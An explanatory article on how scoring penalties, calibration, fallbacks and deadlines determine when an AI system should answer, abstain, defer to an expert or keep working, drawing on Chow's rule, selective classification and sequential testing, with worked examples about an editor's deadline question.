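# How to price abstaining, deferring and guessing for AI systems under deadlines

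## The choice between answering, guessing, deferring and staying silent

An AI system often has to respond without enough information to be sure of the right response. A chatbot may have little basis for an answer, and a robot may be unable to tell whether it can carry out an instruction. The system can answer anyway, say that it does not know, hand the decision to someone else or keep working. Its choice depends partly on how heavily each option is penalised. Test designers set these penalties when they decide how to mark a blank, and developers set them again in training, where scores shape what the system learns to do. In use, the consequences fall on whoever relies on a wrong answer or waits for a missing one.

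Suppose an editor asks an AI assistant what year a bridge opened, ten minutes before the page goes to press at noon. The assistant finds a year and estimates a 70% chance that it is right. It can answer with that year. It can abstain, which means giving no answer and saying so. It can defer, by passing the question to the newspaper's archivist or by asking the editor which of two bridges she means. Or it can keep working and risk missing the deadline.

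Many tests put abstaining and deferring in a single category. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a proposal for language models in medicine, splits that category because one more piece of evidence may resolve some cases, while others need a clinician. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, asking for a missing detail counts as abstention. Two published abstention rates can therefore measure different behaviour.

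The assistant bluffs if it presents the year as known when its chance of being right is too low to justify an answer. It over-abstains if it stays silent or calls the archivist when answering has a higher expected score.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic abstention, where a model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, from safety refusal, where it declines a harmful request that it may be able to fulfil. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), however, includes harmful responses among the reasons to abstain. A penalty for errors is relevant only to abstention from uncertainty, because a correct answer to a harmful request can still be dangerous.

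### The break-even rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If p is the chance of being right, the system gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected score of answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering pays when p − L(1 − p) is above 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

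p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives it this way for training language models. The threshold is a special case of Chow's rule, which comes from early research on machines that recognise characters. The table applies it to the editor's question, at the four penalties that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used in their *Nature* study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

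| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score of answering at p = 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.00 | abstain |

At 70% confidence, silence becomes better than guessing when L exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An editor should therefore prefer silence at that confidence if printing a wrong year does more than 2.3 times as much harm as printing a right one does good. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the research behind the *Nature* study, Vempala leaves the size of the penalty open because it should depend on how much confidence the situation demands.

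A system that follows the rule and knows its own p will, on average, be right on at least a share t of the questions it answers, because p is at least t for each of them. He and colleagues present this as an idealisation, because a trained model may apply the rule imperfectly or estimate p wrongly.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so the system should again answer when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the one with negative marks. The scores 1, t and 0 become 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. With t = 0.75, they become 1, 0 and −3. The incentive stays the same because adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number,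 never changes which option has the higher expected score.

The totals could still mislead a reader who compares two leaderboards, because a system that abstains on every question scores 75% under that reward and zero under the matching penalty.

### What deferring costs

Deferring seldom scores exactly 0, because the archivist may know the year and asking her takes up her time. Let d be the expected score of deferring, which is the value of the other person's answer minus a penalty for asking. The assistant should then answer only if p − L(1 − p) exceeds d, which moves the threshold for p to (L + d)/(1 + L).

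If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one (L = 1), an archivist who is right 95% of the time scores 0.9 points on average. If interrupting her subtracts 0.3 points, the value of deferring, d, is 0.6, and the confidence the assistant needs to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An assistant that is 70% confident should then defer. If interrupting her subtracts 0.6 points, the threshold is 0.65 and the same assistant should answer.

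*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a fuller set of losses for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. For an instruction that is either clear or impossible for the robot to carry out, executing has a loss of 0 if the instruction is clear and 3 if it is impossible. Asking has a loss of 1 in both cases. Refusing has a loss of 4 if the instruction is clear and 0 if it is impossible. When the probability that the instruction is clear is q, the expected losses are 3(1 − q) for executing, 1 for asking and 4q for refusing. The robot should therefore execute when q is above 2/3, refuse when q is below 1/4, and ask in between.

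The band for asking exists only because the penalty for a question is small. Executing and refusing do equally well at q = 3/7, where each loses about 1.7 points on average, so asking would never be the best choice if it lost more than that. High stakes widen the band. Derner sets the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction at 20 and the penalty for asking about one at 2. A robot that cannot tell whether an instruction is clear or unsafe should then execute it only if it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure the instruction is clear. Derner acknowledges that these numbers express an operator's preferences. Another operator could reasonably choose different numbers, which could change the thresholds.

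### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a system gets right, is the case L = 0, because a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. Answering is then worth p, so a guess is never worse than silence and is better whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under any right-or-wrong grading, if some answer must be correct, at least one candidate has a positive chance of being correct and therefore beats abstaining.

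Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors.

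With a penalty of L points per error, the two models earn 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L points per hundred questions, so the second overtakes the first once L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. At L = 1 they score −51 and −4, and a system that abstained on every question would beat both. Nobody had told either model about such a penalty, so these scores do not predict how the models would perform if told.

A penalty of zero is sometimes appropriate. If the editor can check a suggested year in seconds, a wrong suggestion is hardly worse for her than a blank, and she should want the assistant's best guess even at 20% confidence. Zero becomes a problem when developers tune a system on tests with L = 0 and people then use it where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

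### Calibration

The break-even rule depends on the real chance of being right, but the system has only an estimate of it. Calibration is how well the estimate agrees with the real chance. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) state the usual standard, which is that answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. The statistician A. P. Dawid applied the same standard to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%.

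Even with a well-chosen penalty, a poorly calibrated assistant will guess when it shouldn't. Suppose that L = 1 and that the assistant reports 70% confidence on many questions but gets only 45% of them right. Under the rule, it answers because it expects to gain 0.40 points per question, but it loses an average of 0.10.

Raising the penalty L does not correct a poor estimate of p, the probability that an answer is right, and it makes the error matter more. The expected score of answering is (1 + L)(p − t), so an estimate of p that is ten percentage points too high inflates the apparent value of answering by 0.2 points at L = 1 and by 1 point at L = 9.

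AI models are often overconfident, but they can also be underconfident. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one of their tests, each model guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Actuarial tables supplied the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

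At L = 0.25, where the threshold is 0.2, a model with exactly those averages would answer the one-year question and lose about 0.13 points. At L = 9, it would stay silent on the twenty-year question and forgo 0.20 points. The models in the study that reason before answering matched confidence to difficulty much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true chances, against 0.48 for the others.

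Later models still differ a good deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five had worse confidence scores than a system that picks one of the four options at random and reports 25%. The strong models were instead underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. They reported 25% confidence on these questions but were right considerably more often.

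Sánchez (2026) gave six models a small chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 98% confidence on average but was right 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 reported 89% and was right 97% of the time. A confidence adjustment that suited one would make the other's calibration worse.

In one test on research mathematics, a model's confidence far exceeded its success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its mean estimate for the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of them (10.3%).

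If the model had been required to commit to each problem in advance, with 1 point for a solution and −1 for a failure, its estimates would have justified attempting all 87, since each was at or above the threshold of 0.5. Those estimates implied a total of about 20 points, but the actual total would have been −69. With a penalty of 3 points per failure (L = 3), the model would have attempted only the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, solved four of them and finished at −35. Because the model chose the problems itself, the list probably favoured those it had overrated, and the gap between predicted and actual scores might be smaller on a random set.

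Its estimates still helped rank the problems: it solved 4 of those 17 and only 5 of the other 70. Someone with a record of such estimates and their outcomes could convert the stated chances into realistic ones and apply the break-even rule to those, though nine successes are little data to base this on.

Calibration alone is also not enough. A system that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It therefore answers every question at L = 1 and none at L = 3.

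### Abstentions, timeouts and fallbacks

Abstaining before a deadline differs from timing out because abstaining is a decision. Suppose a page goes to press at noon, whether or not an AI assistant has answered the editor's question. If the assistant abstains at 11:52, the editor has eight minutes to call the archivist. If it is still searching at noon, it has timed out, and a tester who counts that as an abstention will mistake a slow system for a cautious one. Under the grading rules of *AgentAbstain*, an authentication failure or a rate limit does not count as abstention, because the agent made no decision. The same reasoning applies to a missed deadline.

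The choice of scoring scheme can hide the same confusion. If a missing answer gets zero points, it is scored as an abstention in a scheme where wrong answers lose L, but as an error in one where abstentions earn t. The two schemes set the same incentives only if the examiner converts the timeout mark along with the others.

Every deadline has a fallback, the action or value that takes effect when no usable answer arrives in time. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) describes an agent that supervises optical fibre production and must decide whether to accept a sample before the next step is due. If its answer is late or invalid, the software rejects the sample. Answering "reject", however quickly, therefore has the same result as not answering.

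Somebody in that laboratory wrote down the fallback. The editor's fallback is that the page appears without a year, or with the year from the last edition, though she may never have thought about it.

The value of staying silent depends on the fallback. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop partway through its reasoning, and the reward for stopping represents the value of the fallback that follows. Scoring abstention at 0 therefore assumes that the result is a harmless blank. Suppose instead that when the assistant stays silent, the page shows the year from the last edition, which has a 60% chance of being right, and that the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 3. Silence is then worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, while answering at 70% is worth −0.2, so the assistant should answer, even though abstaining was the better choice at this penalty in the table. When the fallback is also an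 answer and its errors carry the same penalty, L doesn't affect which option is better, and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the fallback.

Whether a system should keep working also depends on its fallbacks. Barazandeh and colleagues start from a principle of rational metareasoning, the theory of how an agent should spend its thinking time. The principle is that an agent should continue while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from the delay.

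Let L = 1, and suppose that further searching would raise the assistant's chance of being right from 70% to 85% but carries a 20% risk of missing the noon deadline. An answer now is worth 0.40, and an answer after the search is worth 0.70 if it arrives on time. If a timeout leaves a harmless blank, worth 0, searching is worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the assistant should keep searching. If the editor minds an unannounced blank as much as a wrong year, searching is worth 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36, and the assistant should answer at once.

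## The theory of classifiers that may decline to answer

The break-even rule grew out of work on classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read printed characters. When worn print or noise in the device made it hard to tell a 3 from an 8, the machine could reject the character instead of guessing. "Reject" is this literature's word for abstaining. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a cost to each outcome and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost. Later researchers studied harder cases, in which nobody can specify the costs, the costs vary between inputs, the probabilities are wrong, or a person classifies the inputs that the machine rejects.

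### Chow's rule

Let the loss be 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while rejecting has a loss of c. The classifier should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and reject when p is below it.

More generally, let Ce, Cr and Cc be the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer. Answering has an expected cost of pCc + (1 − p)Ce, which is no more than Cr when

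p ≥ (Ce − Cr)/(Ce − Cc).

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, replace c in the rule with the ratio (Cr − Cc)/(Ce − Cc), which equals 1 minus this threshold. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error has costs Cc = −1, Cr = 0 and Ce = L. The threshold is then L/(1 + L), as before, and c is 1/(1 + L). An error penalty of 3 points is therefore equivalent to a rejection cost of 0.25.

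Chow's rule also works when answers are not simply right or wrong. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it for any measure of loss: reject when the expected loss of answering is at least c, the loss assigned to declining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to predicting a number, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is then the mean of the possible values and its expected loss is their variance, so the model should decline when the variance exceeds c. Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and its owner minds a missing prediction as much as one that is six minutes out. The model should decline when the standard deviation of the possible times exceeds six minutes.

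### Prices at which rejection never pays

In a two-class problem, the more probable class has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the expected loss from choosing it is at most 0.5. A classifier should therefore never reject if the loss for rejecting is 0.6. Combes and Ferrie (2015) point out in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, which applies Chow's framework to quantum measurements, that even choosing between the two classes at random would have a lower expected loss. With four classes, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so the upper limit on the rejection loss c rises to 0.75.

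A rejection cost of 0.5 corresponds to an error penalty of 1 point, and a cost of 0.75 to a penalty of a third of a point. An examiner who deducts half a point for errors on true-or-false questions therefore gives a system no reason to abstain, however little it knows. With the same penalty on four-option questions, the system should abstain whenever its confidence is below 33%.

When the rejection penalty c is 0, rejecting every case incurs no loss, so no other policy can do better. Physicists sometimes discard inconclusive measurements without assigning a penalty for doing so, and Combes and Ferrie warn that this can make discarding all the data look optimal.

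### How many errors a rejection prevents

As Combes and Ferrie recount, Chow showed in 1970 that c is also the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections. A classifier that follows Chow's rule answers every case whose error probability is below c. If it starts to reject slightly more cases, the additional ones have an error probability of almost exactly c. A hundred such rejections therefore prevent about 100c errors and lose about 100(1 − c) correct answers.

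Rejections therefore bring diminishing returns. In a two-class problem where p is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the classifier rejects a share 1 − 2c of the cases and gets c² of all cases wrong. If it never rejects (c = 0.5), it errs on 25% of them. At c = 0.4 it rejects 20% of the cases and errs on 16%, nine points fewer. Lowering c from 0.2 to 0.1 also rejects another 20% of the cases, but errors fall by only three points, from 4% to 1%.

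Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derive an upper limit on how often a classifier should reject. Under Chow's rule, each rejected case has an error probability of at least c, so the rejection rate times c cannot exceed the classifier's error rate when it answers everything. At L = 3 (c = 0.25), a system that gets 5% of questions wrong when it has to answer them all should abstain on at most 20%. If it abstains on 30%, it would have scored more on average by answering those questions. A tester can check this without confidence estimates from the system by running the same test twice, once with abstention allowed and once without.

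### A price, a cap on risk or a cap on rejections

Chow's rule starts from a price for each rejection, but a user can instead cap either the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases, or the rejection rate. If the user caps selective risk, the goal is to answer as many cases as possible within that cap. If the user caps the rejection rate, the goal is to minimize selective risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the first problem bounded improvement and the second bounded abstention. Chow considered bounded abstention in 1957 as an alternative to pricing the outcomes.

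*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that all three problems lead to the same kind of policy. The classifier makes its best guess, answers if the expected loss of that guess is below a threshold, and rejects if it is above. This is intuitive because, in each problem, it helps to swap an answered case for a rejected one that carries less risk. Only cases exactly at the threshold need separate treatment. If many cases tie there and the cap leaves room for half of them, the classifier can choose among them at random.

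The three problems differ in how the user arrives at the threshold. A price gives it directly, while the threshold implied by a cap also depends on the mix of cases. A cap on risk is easy to misread as a threshold for each answer, but it limits the average error rate over all answers, so very safe answers leave room for riskier ones. In the example with evenly spread confidence, selective risk is c/2, so a cap of 10% lets the classifier answer cases with an error probability of up to 20%, which covers 40% of the cases. Requiring 90% confidence for every answer would give an error rate of 5% and only half the coverage.

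Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* gives an explicit relation between the rejection cost and the target risk. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds a cap on regret, which measures how far predictions fall short of the best possible ones, and proves that the optimal selector is still a threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The function f makes a prediction for each input x, and g equals 1 if the classifier gives that prediction and 0 if it answers "don't know". Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. The risk-coverage curve, which the paper takes from earlier work by El-Yaniv and Wiener, plots selective risk against coverage as the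 confidence threshold changes. Selective risk is measured per answered case, whereas Chow's trade-off counts errors per case, answered or not, so the slope of the curve is not c.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also show how to enforce a cap on risk for an already trained neural network. Their algorithm ranks a sample of labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold at which the error rate stays under the cap, after a statistical allowance for luck in the sample. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and set the allowance so that the true error rate had less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cap. The first three columns of the table give their results on about 5,000 fresh photographs, and the last two are calculated from those results.

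| Cap on selective risk | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among photographs added since the previous row | Penalty L at which answering those breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | – | – |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% | 10.3 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% | 3.6 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% | 1.0 |

Relaxing the cap from 5% to 6% means answering additional photographs that the network gets wrong half the time, so a 6% cap is less strict than it sounds. The last column lets a user convert between caps and penalties. Someone who considers an error three times as bad as a correct answer is good should choose a cap of about 3%, because the photographs added between the 2% and 3% caps are worth answering at any penalty below 3.6, while those added between 3% and 4% are worth answering only if the penalty is below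 1.9. With another network or harder photographs, a penalty of 3 would correspond to a different cap.

The confidence scores only have to rank the cases for this method to work. They can all be far too high, because the labelled sample shows the error rate that corresponds to each score. But the quality of the ranking matters a great deal. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of ranking the same network's predictions on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 60% coverage. Ranking by the network's largest class score gave an error rate of 10%, while running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and trusting the predictions that varied least gave more than 20%.

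The guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. If users start sending blurrier photographs, the threshold may no longer keep the error rate under the cap.

### When to state a cap instead of a price

Geifman and El-Yaniv favour a cap on risk because users often cannot put meaningful numbers on the costs. Their example is a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. Cheng and colleagues hold that in many real settings the cost of declining is easier to supply than a target rejection rate. Both can be right, because users know different things. An editor can compare the harm of a wrong year with the harm of a blank, so she should specify the cost of declining. A laboratory whose contract allows errors in 1% of its reports should specify a cap on risk. A bank with two employees to review doubtful loan applications already has a cap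 on rejections, set by how many cases they can review.

Caps work badly when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a system may be wrong on 10% of its answers and gets 100 questions. It is 99% sure of 95 of them and 10% sure of the other five. If it answers all 100, its expected error rate is about 5.5%, which is under the cap, but at L = 3 each of the five guesses loses 2.6 points on average. A cap on rejections can cause the opposite mistake. If a system may reject 20% of its questions and aims only for a low error rate, it will reject 20% even when it is at least 97% sure of every answer. A user who states a cap should therefore work out the error penalty it implies, as with the photographs, and do so again when the questions change.

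The method in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) doesn't require the user to set a penalty or a cap. It learns a separate threshold for each class, requiring that the classifier reject more wrong predictions than right ones. That requirement still fixes a trade-off between errors and lost answers. The trade-off would suit few users with a penalty of 3, who want the system to abstain even when it has a 70% chance of being right.

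It is sometimes possible to compare two systems without setting a price on abstaining. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) compares two ways of rejecting the predictions of one classifier, assuming that a rejection costs no more than an error. If both reject the same number of cases, the better one keeps more correct answers. If both keep the same number of correct answers, the better one lets through fewer errors. If both let through the same number of errors, the better one rejects fewer cases. The two OpenAI models on SimpleQA differed in correct answers, errors and abstentions, so ranking them requires at least a rough idea of the price.

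Accuracy on the answered cases is a poor substitute for a penalty on abstaining. Condessa and colleagues note that a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on those cases by rejecting all its wrong predictions, even if it also rejects many correct ones.

### Costs that differ between cases and between errors

The penalty for declining to answer can vary from case to case. Cheng and colleagues write it as c(x), where x is the input. Chow's rule then says to answer when p, the probability of being correct, is above 1 − c(x). Suppose a program is 85% sure of its reading of a scan. In the daytime, with a radiologist in the next room, the penalty for declining might be a tenth of the penalty for an error, and the program should decline. At night it might be three tenths, and the program should answer.

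Different errors can also have different costs. Suppose a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral to a specialist costs 0.4, and let q be the probability that the patient has the disease. Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of 10q, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of 1 − q. The program should therefore answer "healthy" when q is below 0.04, answer "ill" when q is above 0.6 and refer the patient in between. At q = 0.1 it should refer the patient despite a 90% probability of health, but at q = 0.7 it should answer "ill" with only a 70% probability of disease. A single confidence threshold cannot produce both decisions. With these error costs, the limit on the rejection cost also rises from 0.5 to 10/11, or about 0.91.

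*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2010) describes a simple way to build a classifier that can decline to answer. A developer trains one classifier with a heavy penalty for false alarms and another with a heavy penalty for misses, then sends a case for review when the two disagree. If the developer trains them separately, their boundaries can cross, and in some regions the combined verdict makes no sense. Sousa and Cardoso train both as a single problem to keep the boundaries from crossing.

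Users often do not know the costs. *MOBA* (2019) sets out what each approach requires them to specify. To minimise total cost, they must specify the costs of correct answers, errors and rejections. If they cap the rejection rate instead, they don't need a rejection cost, but they must still specify the relative costs of false positives and false negatives. Guan and colleagues try to remove that requirement too, by capping rejections separately for positive and negative cases.

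A data set on abalone, a shellfish, with 335 positive cases and 3,842 negative ones, shows why a single cap on the rejection rate can mislead. An older method, which had an overall cap of 10% and gave both kinds of error equal weight, rejected 30% of the positive cases and 8% of the negative ones. The overall rate concealed this difference. With a 10% cap on each class, the new method rejected 9% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Its sensitivity, the share of positives it detects, was 78%, against 46% for the older method.

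Most of that advantage came from the assumption about how to weight the two kinds of error. When Guan and colleagues reran the older method, giving a missed positive twice the weight of a false alarm, its sensitivity on the abalone data also reached 78%. On the other three data sets in that comparison, its sensitivity was higher than the new method's. A rough guess at the relative weights raised sensitivity about as much as the second cap did, and users who choose two caps are in effect making such a guess.

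### When the probabilities are wrong

A classifier can follow Chow's rule without knowing the probability of every class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) observes that the rule requires only the most probable class and whether that class's probability exceeds 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the classifier answers at 88% just as it does at 96%.

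With two classes, two yes-or-no classifiers are enough. One tests whether the probability of "positive" exceeds 0.2, and the other whether it exceeds 0.8. The system predicts positive if both answer yes, predicts negative if both answer no, and rejects if only the first answers yes. For more classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one such classifier per class to test whether that class's probability exceeds 1 − c. When c is below 0.5, at most one class can pass, because the probabilities add up to 1.

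This helps because neural networks often estimate probabilities badly, and a yes-or-no judgement at one point is easier to learn. The drawback is that the training formula contains c, so a developer who wants a different price has to retrain the model, whereas someone with good probability estimates only has to move the threshold.

Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Fumera and colleagues show this in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) and propose a separate threshold for each class. Suppose L = 3, so the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, but its stated confidence is ten points too high for class A and ten points too low for class B. With a single threshold of 75%, it may answer A when the real chance is as low as 65% and decline to answer B when the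 real chance is as high as 84%. Thresholds of 85% for A and 65% for B correct both mistakes.

Separate confidence thresholds for each class work when the stated confidence is wrong in the same direction throughout a class. They help little if it is too high for some cases in a class and too low for others, since no single threshold suits both. The developer also needs enough labelled cases in each class to set the thresholds.

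None of this protects against an input unlike anything in the training data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for unfamiliar inputs. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. For example, a program trained only on digits may be 95% sure that a letter B is an 8. A penalty for errors high enough to make it abstain would also make it abstain on real digits it is 95% sure of, so it needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs.

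### Learning to defer

A fixed rejection cost ignores what happens to the case afterwards. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the system takes into account how well the person who receives the case is likely to handle it. Let e be the expert's chance of being right and k the points that asking costs. Deferring is then worth e − L(1 − e) − k, and by the earlier threshold for deferral, answering beats it when

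p > e − k/(1 + L).

The system should therefore answer even when it is slightly less reliable than the expert, by a margin that depends on the penalty for asking. Let L = 3, and suppose that an archivist is right 95% of the time and that asking her deducts 0.3 points. Deferring is then worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. An assistant that can defer should answer only when its confidence is above 0.95 − 0.3/4, or 87.5%, compared with 75% without the archivist. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.2 points, which is better than abstaining but worse than deferring.

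The expert makes mistakes too, so raising the penalty does not always favour asking her. In this example, her answer has negative expected value once L exceeds 13. The assistant should then stay silent instead of asking her when its confidence is below the threshold for answering.

An expert's average accuracy can also hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose that six questions in seven concern local bridges, where the archivist is right 99% of the time, and the rest concern foreign ones, where she is right 70% of the time. Her overall accuracy is still about 95%. For local bridges, deferring is worth 0.66 points, so the assistant should answer only when its confidence is above 91.5%. For foreign bridges, deferring is worth −0.5 points, so the assistant should never ask her and return to the 75% threshold.

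Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier to learn such differences. They add an output class, "defer", for handing the case to the expert, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe. On each training example, the classifier earns credit for the correct class and also for "defer" if the expert got that example right. If it learns this perfectly, it defers when the expert is more likely to be right than its own best guess. The developer needs a record of the expert's answers to the training examples, which may be expensive to collect and will go out of date if the expert improves or leaves.

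### When experts have little time

Because staff and money are limited, Guan and colleagues want users to be able to control the rejection rate. A limit on a human expert's time affects which cases the system should send her, as well as how many. The system should rank cases by how much the expert would add to the score, which can differ from ranking them by uncertainty.

In the earlier example, the archivist is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, L = 3, and the charge for asking her is 0.3 points. If the assistant is below 75% confidence, it would otherwise stay silent and score 0, so asking her adds 0.5 points after the charge. At 80% confidence it would otherwise answer, for an expected 0.2 points, so asking her adds 0.3. At 85%, asking her adds 0.1.

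Suppose that among 100 questions, the assistant's confidence is below 75% on 15 and between 75% and 87.5% on another 10. If the archivist has unlimited time, she should get all 25. If she can take only 20, she should get the 15 and the five least certain of the 10, and the assistant should answer the other five. If she can take only 10, the assistant should answer everything above 75%, pass her 10 of the 15 and stay silent on the other five. The shortage lowers the threshold for answering from 87.5% to 75%. Letting her take one more question would then add 0.5 points, and the newspaper can compare that gain with the cost of more archivist hours.

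If the expert is equally good at all 15 of those questions, it doesn't matter which 10 she gets. If five concern foreign bridges, where she is right 70% of the time, those five are the ones to leave unanswered, even if the assistant is least sure of them. When the assistant can't abstain, deferring the questions it is less sure of gains more. A forced answer at 40% confidence is worth −1.4 points, so deferring to an expert whose answer is worth 0.5 points adds 1.9.

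These calculations assume that the assistant has all 100 questions at the start. If the questions arrive through the day, the assistant must decide whether to use one of the archivist's slots now or save it for a question that may need it more. The right threshold then depends on how many slots and hours are left.

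## The theory of waiting when time runs out

Chow's rule treats the system's confidence as fixed. An assistant with minutes left before a deadline can answer now, abstain now, or gather more evidence, which can change its confidence but risks a timeout. Statisticians have studied this choice since the 1940s.

### Sequential testing

*Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) traces the field back to Abraham Wald, who devised a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. Suppose a coin lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time and an observer has to say which. After each toss, the observer updates the probability that it is the 55% coin. Under Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the observer keeps tossing until that probability passes an upper or lower threshold, then names the corresponding coin. If there is no deadline and every toss carries the same penalty, the best thresholds never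 move, so the observer needs the same confidence to stop on the tenth toss as on the hundredth.

According to *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Rapoport and Burkheimer found that an observer who knows the deadline in advance, as a maximum number of observations, should require less evidence for an answer as the remaining observations run out. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, extended the result to an observer who knows only how likely the deadline is to arrive at each moment.

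Their model penalizes wrong answers, each unit of time spent and missing the deadline. They prove that the observer should keep gathering evidence only while the probability of one hypothesis lies inside a band around the middle, and that this band never widens over time. If the deadline is certain to come eventually, the band closes at some point, and the observer should then answer whatever the evidence. The proof compares observers with the same level of confidence at successive steps. The later one would learn just as much from the next observation but is closer to the deadline, so continuing is less attractive relative to stopping.

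Frazier and Yu also simulated the two coins and found that the required confidence should start to fall earlier if the deadline is shorter, if the observer is less sure when it will come, or if the penalty for missing it is larger. The size of the penalty had a modest effect. Each tenfold increase moved the fall earlier by roughly the same amount, because an observer who knows fairly well when the deadline will come can avoid most timeouts by stopping a little sooner.

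The theorem assumes that as time passes without the deadline arriving, the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive soon. This assumption fails if, for example, an editor closes the page at 11:30 on some days and at noon on others. An assistant still running at 11:31 has about half an hour left and can go back to requiring more evidence.

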